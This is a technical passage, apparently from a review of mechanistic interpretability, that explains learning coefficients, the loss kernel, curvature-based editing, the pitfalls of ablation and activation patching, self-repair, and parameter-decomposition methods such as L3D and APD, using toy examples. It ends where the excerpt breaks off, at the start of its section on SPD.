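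The second change is to stop ε from going to zero. They define a coefficient for each tolerance,

λ(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε

and call 2λ(ε) the effective parameter count. The idea is that a trained network consists of an algorithm plus some noise that nobody needs to interpret. For instance, researchers have found parts of a transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) whose removal actually improves the loss. In their example, the loss is c²w² + w⁴ with a small c. Above a tolerance of about c⁴ the quartic term dominates and λ(ε) is close to 1/4, while far below it the quadratic term takes over and λ(ε) is 1/2. (They print the crossover as c^(1/4), apparently a slip, since the two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴.)

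This deals with noise but makes the problem with rare inputs worse. If w can vary only between −1 and 1 and the loss is p·w², every permitted value is within tolerance once ε exceeds p, and λ(ε) drops to zero. Detecting such a direction requires examining parts of the data separately.

### One head at a time, and on code alone

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) took the first step towards this by estimating λ throughout the training of transformers in two settings. Changes in λ divided training into stages, and most of these stages coincided with interpretable changes in the network's structure and behaviour. For example, a small two-layer language model first learned which token tends to follow which, then learned longer phrases. It next developed attention heads that attend to the previous token, and then induction heads, which find an earlier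 occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, but narrowed the measurement in two ways. For the weight-refined coefficient, they varied only the weights of one component, such as an attention head. For the data-refined coefficient, they replaced the training data with another set of texts. In the three-weight network, for instance, λ is 1 on all the data but 1/2 on either kind of input alone.

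Wang et al. plotted each head's weight-refined coefficient over training, and the curves fell into groups that matched what the heads did. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, tended to end with low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many common token sequences ended with high ones.

Two induction heads had almost identical coefficients on the full data, but one head's coefficient was considerably higher on computer code alone. The researchers took this to mean that this head specialised in patterns common in code. Ablating the two heads supported this interpretation. The examples where removing this head hurt performance most had more punctuation and special characters than those where removing the other did. On code, the second layer's memorising heads had much lower coefficients than its induction heads.

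Wang et al. also measured the heads on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can produce only fairly simple patterns. Late in training the coefficients on this text fell, especially for the memorising heads in the first layer. The drop was odd because ablations showed that these heads still helped predict such sequences. Wang et al. guessed that the heads had begun to pass information to the second layer. They tested this on nested brackets by ablating the first-layer heads only where their output fed into a bracket-matching head in the second layer. This raised the loss, starting at about the point in training when they expected the change.

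These results are encouraging because an independent test supports the geometry in each case. But Wang et al. trust only the ordering of their estimates, and they had to follow the heads throughout training to group them confidently. The definition is also a problem because it requires the trained weights to be a minimum of the loss on the chosen texts, and a network trained on a mixture could usually do better on code if it were allowed to do worse on everything else. A behavioral loss would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to choose code as a category before measuring.

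### Letting the inputs group themselves

The loss kernel removes the need to choose a category. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, sample weights near the trained ones, as for λ, and record the loss on every input for each sample. For inputs z and z′ the kernel is the covariance

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

taken over the sampled weights w. It is large and positive if the same changes to the weights damage the network's performance on both inputs. If two tasks depend on entirely separate weights, and the loss is a sum of one part for each, theory predicts a covariance of zero between them.

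Adam et al. tested this prediction on a two-layer transformer trained to add and to divide modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two operations. They compared 10,000 inputs, half from each task. A two-dimensional map based on the kernel showed a cluster for each task, plus a small third cluster for divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero. Covariances between inputs from different tasks were close to zero, and those between inputs from the same task were much larger. They also described each input by how much its loss rose on average, and a single axis separated the two tasks with a score of 0.931, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

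The network was designed to encourage separate mechanisms, but Adam et al. acknowledge that they don't know whether it has them. Two losses can also have zero covariance when they depend on the same weights. Suppose one loss is (a + b)² and the other is (a − b)², where the weights a and b vary independently with the same normal distribution around zero. The losses are uncorrelated because they depend on different directions in parameter space, and directions are arguably the right thing to detect when looking for mechanisms. However, the kernel only groups inputs and doesn't identify these directions, so someone still has to find out which weights are responsible.

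A map of 10,000 photographs, produced from the kernel of an image classifier called Inception-v1, separated animals from objects, with dogs, birds and insects in separate regions. The same analysis of the untrained network showed no coherent structure, so the grouping seems to come from training rather than from similar images affecting any network similarly.

### What lies in the flat directions

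If directions that few inputs use look flat on average, removing the flattest directions should damage some abilities and spare others. Merullo and colleagues tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

They used an approximation to the Fisher matrix called K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. Let a be the activations entering a weight matrix W, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. K-FAC needs only two averages over the data,

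A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]

and approximates W's part of the Fisher matrix by their Kronecker product, which contains every product of an entry of G with an entry of A. For a matrix that maps 768 numbers to 3,072, this means storing about 10 million numbers instead of 5.6 trillion.

Pairing an eigenvector u of G with an eigenvector v of A gives a parameter direction uvᵀ, whose approximate curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. The curvature is low if the activations rarely extend far along v, or if changes along u rarely affect the loss. The original matrix W is the sum of these directions, each weighted by uᵀWv.

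The main experiments used OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. The researchers estimated the averages from about 20 million tokens. They ranked the directions by curvature, kept the highest ones that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the matrix's components along the rest to zero. They did this to two of the matrices in each of three feed-forward layers, out of 32 in the model.

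In the recitation test, the model was given the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised from its training data and had to reproduce the next 48. It did so for 99.9 per cent of the passages before the edit and 3.4 per cent after. For a separate set of famous quotations, exact recitation fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. With a rival method that learns from examples of what to forget, the model could still recite 60 per cent of the quotations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and its perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

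Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220. It still recalled most facts of common types, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent.

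Much of this happens because averaging over all the data dilutes the curvature of rarely used directions. K-FAC can exaggerate the dilution because it multiplies the average for the activations by the average for the gradients. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 100 on one passage in a million and zero on the rest, so its true average is 0.0001. If the activations and the gradients are both nonzero along it only on that passage, K-FAC divides by a million in each average, and its estimate falls to 0.0000000001.

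The experiment is weaker evidence about curvature in particular. Merullo et al. also tried discarding the smallest components in the singular value decomposition of the weight matrices, a method that doesn't use the data. In the 7-billion-weight model this worked about as well, leaving 3.0 per cent of the passages and 17.5 per cent of the quotations. The curvature method had a clearer advantage on quotations in a 1-billion-weight model, where it left 27.7 per cent and the singular value method left 39.6 per cent. The researchers also used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, so the procedure relied partly on examples of what it was meant to remove.

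It is also unclear why arithmetic suffered. Merullo et al. leave open whether the model memorised many sums or has a precise general procedure that relies on directions few other tasks use. Either way, the model uses some of its flat directions. *CrispEdit* (2026) adds information to a language model by changing it only along directions of low curvature, again using K-FAC, to preserve its existing capabilities. Benchmarks of common abilities might well miss damage to rarely used facts stored in those directions.

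A curvature spectrum can't in general separate one rare mechanism from another, even with the exact Fisher matrix. Suppose a network has two weights and one output, and the output's gradient is (1, 0) on 1 per cent of the inputs, (0, 1) on another 1 per cent and zero on the rest. The averaged matrix has 0.01 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. Gradients of (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) on the same inputs would give the same matrix, up to rounding, although each direction now mixes the two weights. Every direction in this plane has the same average curvature, so any two directions at right angles can be the eigenvectors. To recover the right pair, a method has to use the fact that each direction matters on different inputs, and averaging removes that information.

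## What an ablation can and cannot show

An ablation can recover information that averaging over the data loses, because one can remove a part of the network and look at the output on a single input. It can show that the part is necessary on that input, meaning that removing it changes the output, or that it is sufficient, meaning that removing everything else leaves the output unchanged. In the three-weight network, c is necessary and sufficient on the rare inputs. On the common inputs, a is necessary but not sufficient, because the output also depends on b.

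### A cancelling pair and a backup pair

Such claims are harder to establish when parts interact. Suppose a network's output on some input is 5 + a + b, where part a contributes 3 and part b contributes −3. These parts form a cancelling pair. If another network's output is max(a, b) and both parts contribute 3, they form a backup pair.

| | Cancelling pair: 5 + a + b | Backup pair: max(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
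| Nothing removed | 5 | 3 |
| a removed | 2 | 3 |
| b removed | 8 | 3 |
| Both removed | 5 | 0 |

Removing both parts of the cancelling pair at once doesn't change the output, so an experimenter may conclude that the network uses neither. Removing either part alone suggests that it uses both. In the backup pair, each part looks useless when removed on its own, but deleting both for that reason would break the network. Either part is enough to produce the output, so there are two minimal accounts of it, one containing only a and the other only b. No experiment that only removes a and b can provide evidence for one account over the other.

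*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes such interactions as logic gates. The maximum behaves like an OR gate, since one input is enough, and the product a·b in the three-weight network behaves like an AND gate, since it needs both. Experimenters can start from a normal run and corrupt parts of it (noising), or start from a corrupted run and restore parts (denoising). The paper proves that noising can't recover a complete OR gate and denoising can't recover a complete AND gate. In the backup pair, corrupting one part leaves the output at 3, but restoring either part after both are corrupted raises it from 0 to 3. In the product, removing either factor reduces the output to zero, but restoring only one of two missing factors leaves it at zero.

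### What to put in place of the part

Removing an activation means replacing it with some other value, and zero is often a poor choice. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on every input and the next layer has a bias that subtracts 10. The neuron carries no information about the input, yet setting it to zero shifts the activations downstream. Li and Subramani, who used zero ablation for their main experiments, acknowledge that zero is an arbitrary value for the model.

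Mean ablation replaces the part's value with its average over some reference set. In this example the average is 10, and using it changes nothing. Resample ablation uses the part's value on another input. If researchers choose that input to differ in one respect, such as which of two names comes first, the procedure is usually called activation patching. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the constant that gives the lowest loss.

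None of these replacement values is neutral in general. If the neuron outputs 9 on half the inputs and 11 on the rest, its mean is 10, which it never outputs. A resampled value is one the neuron does output, but it may be inconsistent with the other activations in the same run.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacements on a single scale. They paired true statements with false ones that differ only in the fact asserted. If a neuron's value is a on the statement being tested and a′ on its partner, then replacing it with v gives a dose of

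λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

The dose is 1 if v is the original value, 0 if it is halfway between the two values, and −1 if it is the partner's value. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its size. On the false statement the dose is +2, so an ablation meant to remove the signal doubles it. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average, but not for every pair of statements.

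It isn't clear whether zero ablation or mean ablation is harsher. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive because it requires keeping more components to preserve performance. But in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, zero ablation usually led to much smaller circuits than mean ablation. A commenter on that post said their own experiments had generally shown the opposite. A claim that a part is unnecessary therefore means little unless we know which replacement was used.

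### Removing weights instead

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that ablating weights doesn't require choosing a baseline for activations. If parameter components add up to the network's weights, removing one means leaving it out of the sum.

Ablating parameters is less different from ablating activations than it sounds. A rank-one piece uvᵀ of a weight matrix turns the activations h into u(v·h), so multiplying the piece by a mask m has the same effect as multiplying the number v·h by m at that matrix. Removing the piece is therefore zero ablation of that number at that matrix. A piece that always supplies the same constant will count as necessary on every input under this test, but would count as idle under mean ablation. Both results are defensible, because the piece carries no information about the input but the network does need it.

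Weights do allow finer experiments, because an activation may feed several later computations and one can cut these connections separately. For instance, a network can compute the maximum as

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

When a and b are both 3, the ReLU neuron outputs zero and the whole output comes directly from a. Setting the activation a to zero everywhere switches the neuron on, and the output stays at 3. Removing only the weight that carries a directly to the output leaves the neuron off, so the output drops to 0. In this network, a supplies the output and b is the backup. The formula b + ReLU(a − b) gives the same maximum with the roles reversed. Ablating the activations a and b has the same effect on the output of both networks, but ablating individual weights can distinguish them.

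### Self-repair

Researchers first found backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". Three attention heads, known as name movers, copy this name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's score for the right name normally exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

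McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-weight model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can calculate a layer's direct contribution to the predicted token's score. Removing the layer should lower the score by at least that much, and by more if later layers depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. When they removed an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Some attention layers began to contribute more, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the predicted token's score, lowered it less.

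The researchers who discovered the backup heads suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But this model was trained without dropout, which makes its self-repair rather puzzling, because self-repair protects the model against a kind of damage it never encounters in use.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models as they processed ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many of the later heads, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

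They attribute possibly 30 per cent of the effect to normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its final scores. Suppose the final vector is (4, 3), the model divides it by its length, and the first entry of the result is the correct token's score. The length is 5, so the score is 0.8. A head that wrote (1, 3) contributed 0.2 of this. Without the head, the vector is (3, 0), its length is 3, and the score is 1. The score rises because the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number, even though no other part of the network has taken over the head's job.

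Other parts of the network also contribute to self-repair. In the name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair to two heads that normally counteract the name movers. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to counteract.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is the general explanation. They studied one true-or-false task in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion weights. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the difference between the scores for "true" and "false". They changed these neurons' signal by a dose λ and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the answer. Within the normal range of doses, from −1 to 1, the contribution E was close to a straight line:

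E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, where λ is 1, the direction contributes −2, which counts against the right answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes 1. To a researcher who compares only these two states, the direction looks like a backup that has switched on, but its contribution follows the same rule in both. Of the 81 directions, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a reliably positive one. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 reasonably well, which is hard to reconcile with a backup that suddenly switches on.

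On this view, much self-repair involves a cancelling pair in which b depends on a. Removing a also reduces b's opposition to it, so the output changes by less than a's own contribution. The evidence is good for this task, but the researchers chose the directions for their connection with words about truth and falsehood, and they admit that other tasks may differ. They estimate that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5 per cent of the response they audited, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure for ordinary text. In the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach each followed a line with a negative slope, and the other three did not follow a line.

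True backups would be harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part under any method that scores parts one by one in the intact model. In the backup pair, removing b has the same effect as removing a part that never matters, which is none, as long as a is present. Removing b lowers the output by 3 only after a is gone.

The method therefore measures how much the effect of removing each head grows after the name movers are removed. Ranking GPT-2's heads this way separated the eight known backups from the rest with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, gave a score of 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general. However, someone must first supply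 the primary set of heads, in this case the name movers.

### Patching a direction that the network does not use

Self-repair can hide a part that matters. Activation patching can have the opposite fault and make a part seem to matter when the network normally makes no use of it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that just copies its input:

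x → (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) → 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from a run on x = 5. Replacing h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching only the direction in which h₁ and h₂ increase equally has the same effect. The two runs differ along this direction because h₁ is 1 in one and 5 in the other. The patch adds 2 to both units, giving (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would see if the direction carried the signal, but the patch produces it by activating h₂, which is always 0 in normal use.

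Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the name task. They used optimisation to find a direction in one feed-forward layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching it reduced the model's margin between the names by 46.7 per cent on average, even though patching the whole layer slightly increased the margin. They then removed the portion of the direction that the layer's output matrix ignores. This should make no difference if the rest carries the signal, but the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream did much better, with reductions of 140.7 per cent before this correction and 127.5 per cent after it. (Anything above 100 per cent means that the average preference reversed.)

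Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that h₃, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal in the small network, would fail the same check. Removing the part of its direction that does not affect the output changes the result of patching from 5 to 1.8. They also point out that the suspect patch in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov et al. had defended their use of the margin by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so a component that shifts the margin by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

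The small network also contains a cancelling pair in the right coordinates. When x = 3, the first two units are (3, 0), which is the sum of (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5). The output doubles the second unit, so these two pieces contribute 3 and −3, and h₃ contributes 3. Patching along the suspect direction changes only one piece of the pair.

This leaves open which description is right. Makelov and colleagues concede that one can rotate the hidden layer's coordinates so that the suspect direction carries the whole signal and the other two directions contribute nothing. This description is as short as the one based on h₃. But in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream. Their results would otherwise also imply that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components contains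 a pair of signals that exactly cancel, which they find implausible.

Later work extends the problem beyond this construction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if the change does not affect later layers, but it can also activate hidden pathways that produce the expected answer in a way the network never uses without the intervention. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tries to distinguish the two cases. One obstacle it describes is that nobody knows which successful interventions in a real network succeeded for the right reason.

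### Requiring every combination to work

Many of these difficulties come from relying on a single intervention. Removing both halves of a cancelling pair tests only one combination of parts, and a different combination would have revealed the problem. The commenter on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* who works on parameter decomposition thinks this happens often. In a large enough network, one can keep very few parts and still get almost any result by removing important parts whose effects cancel.

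Bushnaq and colleagues start from the idea, which they share with Braun and colleagues, that unused mechanisms should be removable, and turn it into a much stricter test. They give each component c a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input, which estimates how far the network needs that component. They then multiply each component by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A component with importance 1 always stays whole, while one with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. The test is that the output should stay approximately the same for every permitted combination of masks. In terms of whole components, every subset that includes the important ones must be sufficient.

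In the cancelling pair, the output is 5 + 3m_a − 3m_b, which stays at 5 for all permitted masks only if both parts have importance 1. The test therefore exposes the hidden cancellation by rejecting the claim that the network uses neither part. In the backup pair, if a has importance 1 and b has importance 0, the output is max(3, 3m_b), which is 3 whatever the mask on b. The reverse assignment also passes, so the test still accepts two different minimal accounts of the backup pair.

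Partial masks matter because removing part of a component may change the output even when removing all of it does not. Suppose a mask value m scales a component's weights in two layers. The component adds 4m to the output through a weight in one layer and subtracts 4m² through a path that uses its weights in both. Its total contribution is 0 at m = 0 and at m = 1, but 1 at m = 0.5.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the strict version of the test with a deliberately absurd decomposition. It has one component for each input in the dataset, which produces the right output on that input and has importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. A final component, which is never important, makes the total equal the network's real weights. If the test only required removing all the unimportant components together, this decomposition would pass perfectly. But it is a lookup table of the data that one could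 build without looking inside the network, and it would explain nothing about new inputs.

The simplest case is a network with one weight, f(x) = 3x, and a dataset of two inputs. The components are 3 for the first input, 3 for the second and −3 to bring the total back to 3. On the first input, keeping only the first component gives the correct output, 3x. Keeping the second component as well gives 6x, so the decomposition fails the stricter test. It looked good because the two components that are supposed to be idle on the first input, 3 and −3, cancel each other.

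Their other argument is about combining explanations. Suppose S₁ contains the components that matter on input x₁, and S₂ those that matter on x₂. To explain both inputs, one would naturally take the union of S₁ and S₂. The union is a permitted subset on each input because it contains every component that matters there, plus some that don't. If the decomposition passes the test, the union therefore gives approximately the right output on both inputs. Taking further unions could extend the explanation to a behaviour such as closing brackets, and eventually to the whole network. With the lookup table, the first step fails because the union of the two explanations gives 6x.

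The union can still hide a backup pair. If the explanation of one input includes a and the explanation of another includes b, the two together give the right maximum on both inputs. The network would then appear to use different mechanisms on the two inputs, even though both mechanisms were available on each.

*Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 method for automatically checking hypotheses about a network, has a similar aim but works on activations. It resamples them from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this shouldn't matter. Scrubbing therefore tests the network with values that occur naturally, whereas the test above scales components of the weights. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* suggests that ideas like causal scrubbing are on the right track for measuring whether a circuit is faithful, but "possibly too strict". The masks may be too strict in a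 similar way.

### How strict to be

In the small language model, about 9,767 of the 9,972 subcomponents in use are unnecessary at a typical token. Even if each of the unnecessary ones could only be kept or removed, there would be 2^9,767 combinations, which is too many to test, so researchers have to sample the masks.

The simplest way is to draw each r at random. This catches some bad decompositions, such as the one that splits the weight c of the three-weight network into 1,000 tiny pieces. Random masks remove about half of c at once, and the output on the rare inputs drops by about 0.5.

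Random masks are much less likely than deliberately chosen ones to reveal a cancellation. Suppose 10,000 supposedly idle pieces each contribute 0.001 to the output, half with a plus sign and half with a minus sign, so that they sum to zero. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.03, but keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones changes it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues search for such combinations with an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the masks by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible. Their method for decomposing a network's weights uses both random and adversarial masks in training. They found that when decompositions were trained without the adversary, some combinations produced larger errors than random sampling had indicated.

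Whether those 10,000 pieces reveal a real fault depends on what they are. In theoretical models of computation in superposition, a network contains more circuits than neurons and uses only a few of them on each input. The idle circuits still add a little interference, which stays small because their contributions have unrelated signs and mostly cancel. It seems reasonable to say that the network isn't using these circuits. But an unlimited adversary can remove the ones that push the output down and keep the ones that push it up, so that their interference adds up to a large error. To pass the test, the decomposition would have to count all the idle circuits as important, which would hide the sparse mechanisms the test was meant to reveal.

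To remedy this, they make the adversary choose one set of values r for a whole batch of inputs when they evaluate a decomposition. A systematic fault still shows up, because the same masks do damage on many inputs, but noise is harder to exploit. If the signs of the 10,000 contributions are unrelated from one input to the next, the best shared masks for 128 inputs can change the output by only about 0.4 on average, compared with 5 if the adversary can choose new masks for each input. Noise still has some influence, and how much depends on the batch size.

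Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't have a fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations someone might want to perform in practice, and on which inputs. For instance, one might want to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing components that matter only in texts about biology. The model should then behave as before on other texts. The masks chosen for this are very unlikely to be tuned to the noise on some unrelated input, and if they were, the damage would probably be confined to that input. But a lookup table, or anything like it, could fail on many texts.

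They also concede that the idle circuits are slightly involved in the computation. Leaving these circuits out gives a shorter description, which they call "mostly mechanistically faithful". Whether a description counts as faithful therefore depends on how much error is tolerated, as does whether a direction counts as degenerate.

The test can also be too strict because it masks rank-one subcomponents separately, even when several belong to one mechanism and only make sense to remove together. Masks, like other interventions, can also push activations outside their normal range. If the output stays the same under these conditions, that is fairly strong evidence that the masked parts were not needed, but a changed output is weaker evidence that they were, because the network may never encounter the state that the masks created.

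## Splitting the weights of toy networks

The masking test can only be used on a decomposition that someone has already found. In 2025, researchers published three methods that search for directions a network uses on few inputs, without first sorting the inputs into categories. They tested the methods mainly on toy networks, which are simple enough that researchers usually know in advance what a method should find.

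### Rebuilding gradients from a shared list

Chrisman and colleagues released Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) in April 2025. It works on the gradient for each input, which has no component along parameter directions that are flat to first order for that input. If a network uses only a few mechanisms at a time, each input's gradient should be a combination of a few directions from a shared list.

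A network with many outputs has a separate gradient for each of them, so Chrisman et al. first reduce the output to a single number. They use the divergence D between the output on an input x and some reference output y, and take its gradient with respect to the weights:

g = ∇D(f(x; θ), y)

They considered the average output as a reference, but an average can be something the network would never produce. They settled on the network's output for another input, drawn at random. Training then repeats four steps:

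1. Pair every input in a batch with a random reference and compute g at the trained weights.
2. Multiply g by a matrix V_in, which gives one coefficient for each direction on the list.
3. Keep the largest tenth of the coefficients in the batch, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply the result by a second matrix V_out, whose columns are the directions, to get a reconstruction ĝ. Then adjust both matrices to reduce |g − ĝ| / |g|.

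A direction has as many entries as the network has weights, so L3D saves memory by building each one from low-rank pieces.

On the network that stores five features in two dimensions, L3D found five directions, each closely matching the weights that encode and decode one feature. The reconstruction error was 19 per cent, which Chrisman et al. attributed to interference between features that are active together. They expected less interference in wider networks, which have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions.

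Chrisman et al. also tested whether L3D could separate circuits that share weights. In their second network, every output is a different weighted sum of all ten inputs, so the weights leading to each output carry part of the computation for every input. L3D found ten directions, one per input, with an error of 6.4 per cent. The coefficients they estimated from these directions had a squared correlation of 0.92 with the true values.

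A third network had 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in each group were always active together. Each group's circuit should have rank five. L3D was allowed eight directions and used six, one per group. But rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients almost as well as rank-five ones, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a direction contains a whole circuit.

Among the toy networks, the one that squares each of five inputs had the highest error, 32 per cent. Chrisman et al. attribute much of this error to their settings, which allowed each input a tenth of the five directions on average, or only half a direction. When they gave L3D three directions, it learned three of the squares but not the other two.

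Moving the weights along one direction mostly affected the computation that direction corresponded to. In the five-feature network, it mainly changed the output on inputs containing the corresponding feature, with small changes where other features interfered. Moving far enough switched the feature off altogether. In the squares network, the other outputs did eventually change, though far less than the relevant one. Moving along two directions at once changed the two relevant outputs almost independently.

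### Gradients and weights point different ways

L3D describes which changes to the weights would matter on an input, not which part of the weights the network is using. In the three-weight network, a·b·ReLU(x₁) + c·ReLU(x₂), changing a and b from 1 to a = 2 and b = 0.5 leaves the outputs the same. On the common inputs, the gradient of the output is then (0.5, 2, 0), because a small change to b gets multiplied by the larger weight a. But the weights in use on those inputs are (2, 0.5, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.47.

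The difference matters for deleting the computation. Subtracting (2, 0.5, 0) from the weights leaves (0, 0, 1), which outputs zero on the common inputs and still handles the rare ones. Subtracting the weights' component along the gradient leaves a = 1.76 and b = −0.44. The output on the common inputs is then −0.78, so the computation has changed sign instead of disappearing.

The other two methods split the weights themselves into pieces that must add up to the original weights. Braun and colleagues introduced the first, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in January 2025. It uses three losses to train C parameter components P₁, …, P_C, each a vector with as many entries as θ.

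The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.

The minimality loss takes two passes through the network. The first estimates how much each component matters on the current input, using the attribution

A_c(x) = √( average over outputs o of (∇f_o · P_c)² )

This is a first-order estimate of how much the outputs would change if one removed P_c. In the example above, the component (2, 0.5, 0) has an attribution of 0.5·2 + 2·0.5 = 2 on the common inputs, and (0, 0, 1) has an attribution of 0. Removing the first component changes the output by 1, so the estimate is twice the true change, but it ranks the components correctly. APD then keeps the components with the largest attributions in the batch, adds them up, and runs the network a second time with the sum as its weights. The loss is the difference between this output and the original one. In some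 experiments Braun et al. also trained the kept components to reproduce hidden activations, because a different computation might give the same output.

The simplicity loss penalises the rank of the kept components. Rank changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. APD instead raises each singular value of each matrix to a power p below 1 and adds up the results. With p = 0.5, the penalty is 1 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 0, and 1.68 for a matrix with the same Frobenius norm but singular values 0.71 and 0.71.

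Braun et al. derive the last two losses from the idea that a good decomposition gives a short description of what the network does on each input. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and recording the strength of each rank-one piece takes another 8 bits. If the network needs two rank-one pieces on an input, describing them takes 36 bits as separate components and 26 bits as a single component of rank two. If it needs only one of them, the description takes 18 bits with separate components and still takes 26 with the merged one. Merging therefore shortens the average description if the network needs both pieces on more than 44 per cent of the inputs where it needs either. Recording strengths more precisely raises this threshold, so whether two pieces form one component or two depends partly on the precision the researcher chooses.

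### What goes wrong with attributions and ranks

On the five-feature network, APD found the five columns of W that Braun et al. had expected. The cosine between each column and its matching component averaged 0.998, but the components were about 11 per cent too short. With forty features in ten dimensions, they were 6.5 per cent too short. Braun et al. suspect that the simplicity loss, which favours small singular values, conflicts with the minimality loss.

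APD was also hard to tune. The user has to choose how many components it keeps, and in a real network nobody knows the right number. In the network with 100 inputs described below, an average of one input was active at a time. When APD kept 1.28 components per input, it spread the computation for some inputs over several components. When it kept exactly one, more components handled two inputs. Braun et al. also built a two-layer network by hand, in which separate sets of neurons approximated four curves. APD split it roughly as intended, but they say they picked this result from many runs and that small changes in the settings led to very different ones.

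Saturated softmaxes cause another problem. In the earlier example of an attention head with scores of 20 and 0, a component that supplies the score of 20 would get an attribution close to zero, so APD would probably leave it out and train other components to replace it. L3D could make the same error, because the component barely shows up in the gradients that L3D reconstructs.

The use of rank also has a conceptual problem, because APD adds up the ranks of a component's matrices, and the number of matrices depends on how the network is divided into layers. A function computed by a single neuron needs a rank-one piece in the matrix leading into that neuron and another in the matrix leading out. If neurons in two layers share the same function, the component needs four such pieces and the penalty roughly doubles, even though the function is no more complicated. Braun et al. would like a measure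 that doesn't depend on layers, and speculate that some version of the weight-refined learning coefficient could provide one.

Finally, every component in APD takes as much memory as the whole network, which rules out large models.

### Learning which pieces the network can spare

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in June 2025, was a response to most of these problems. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

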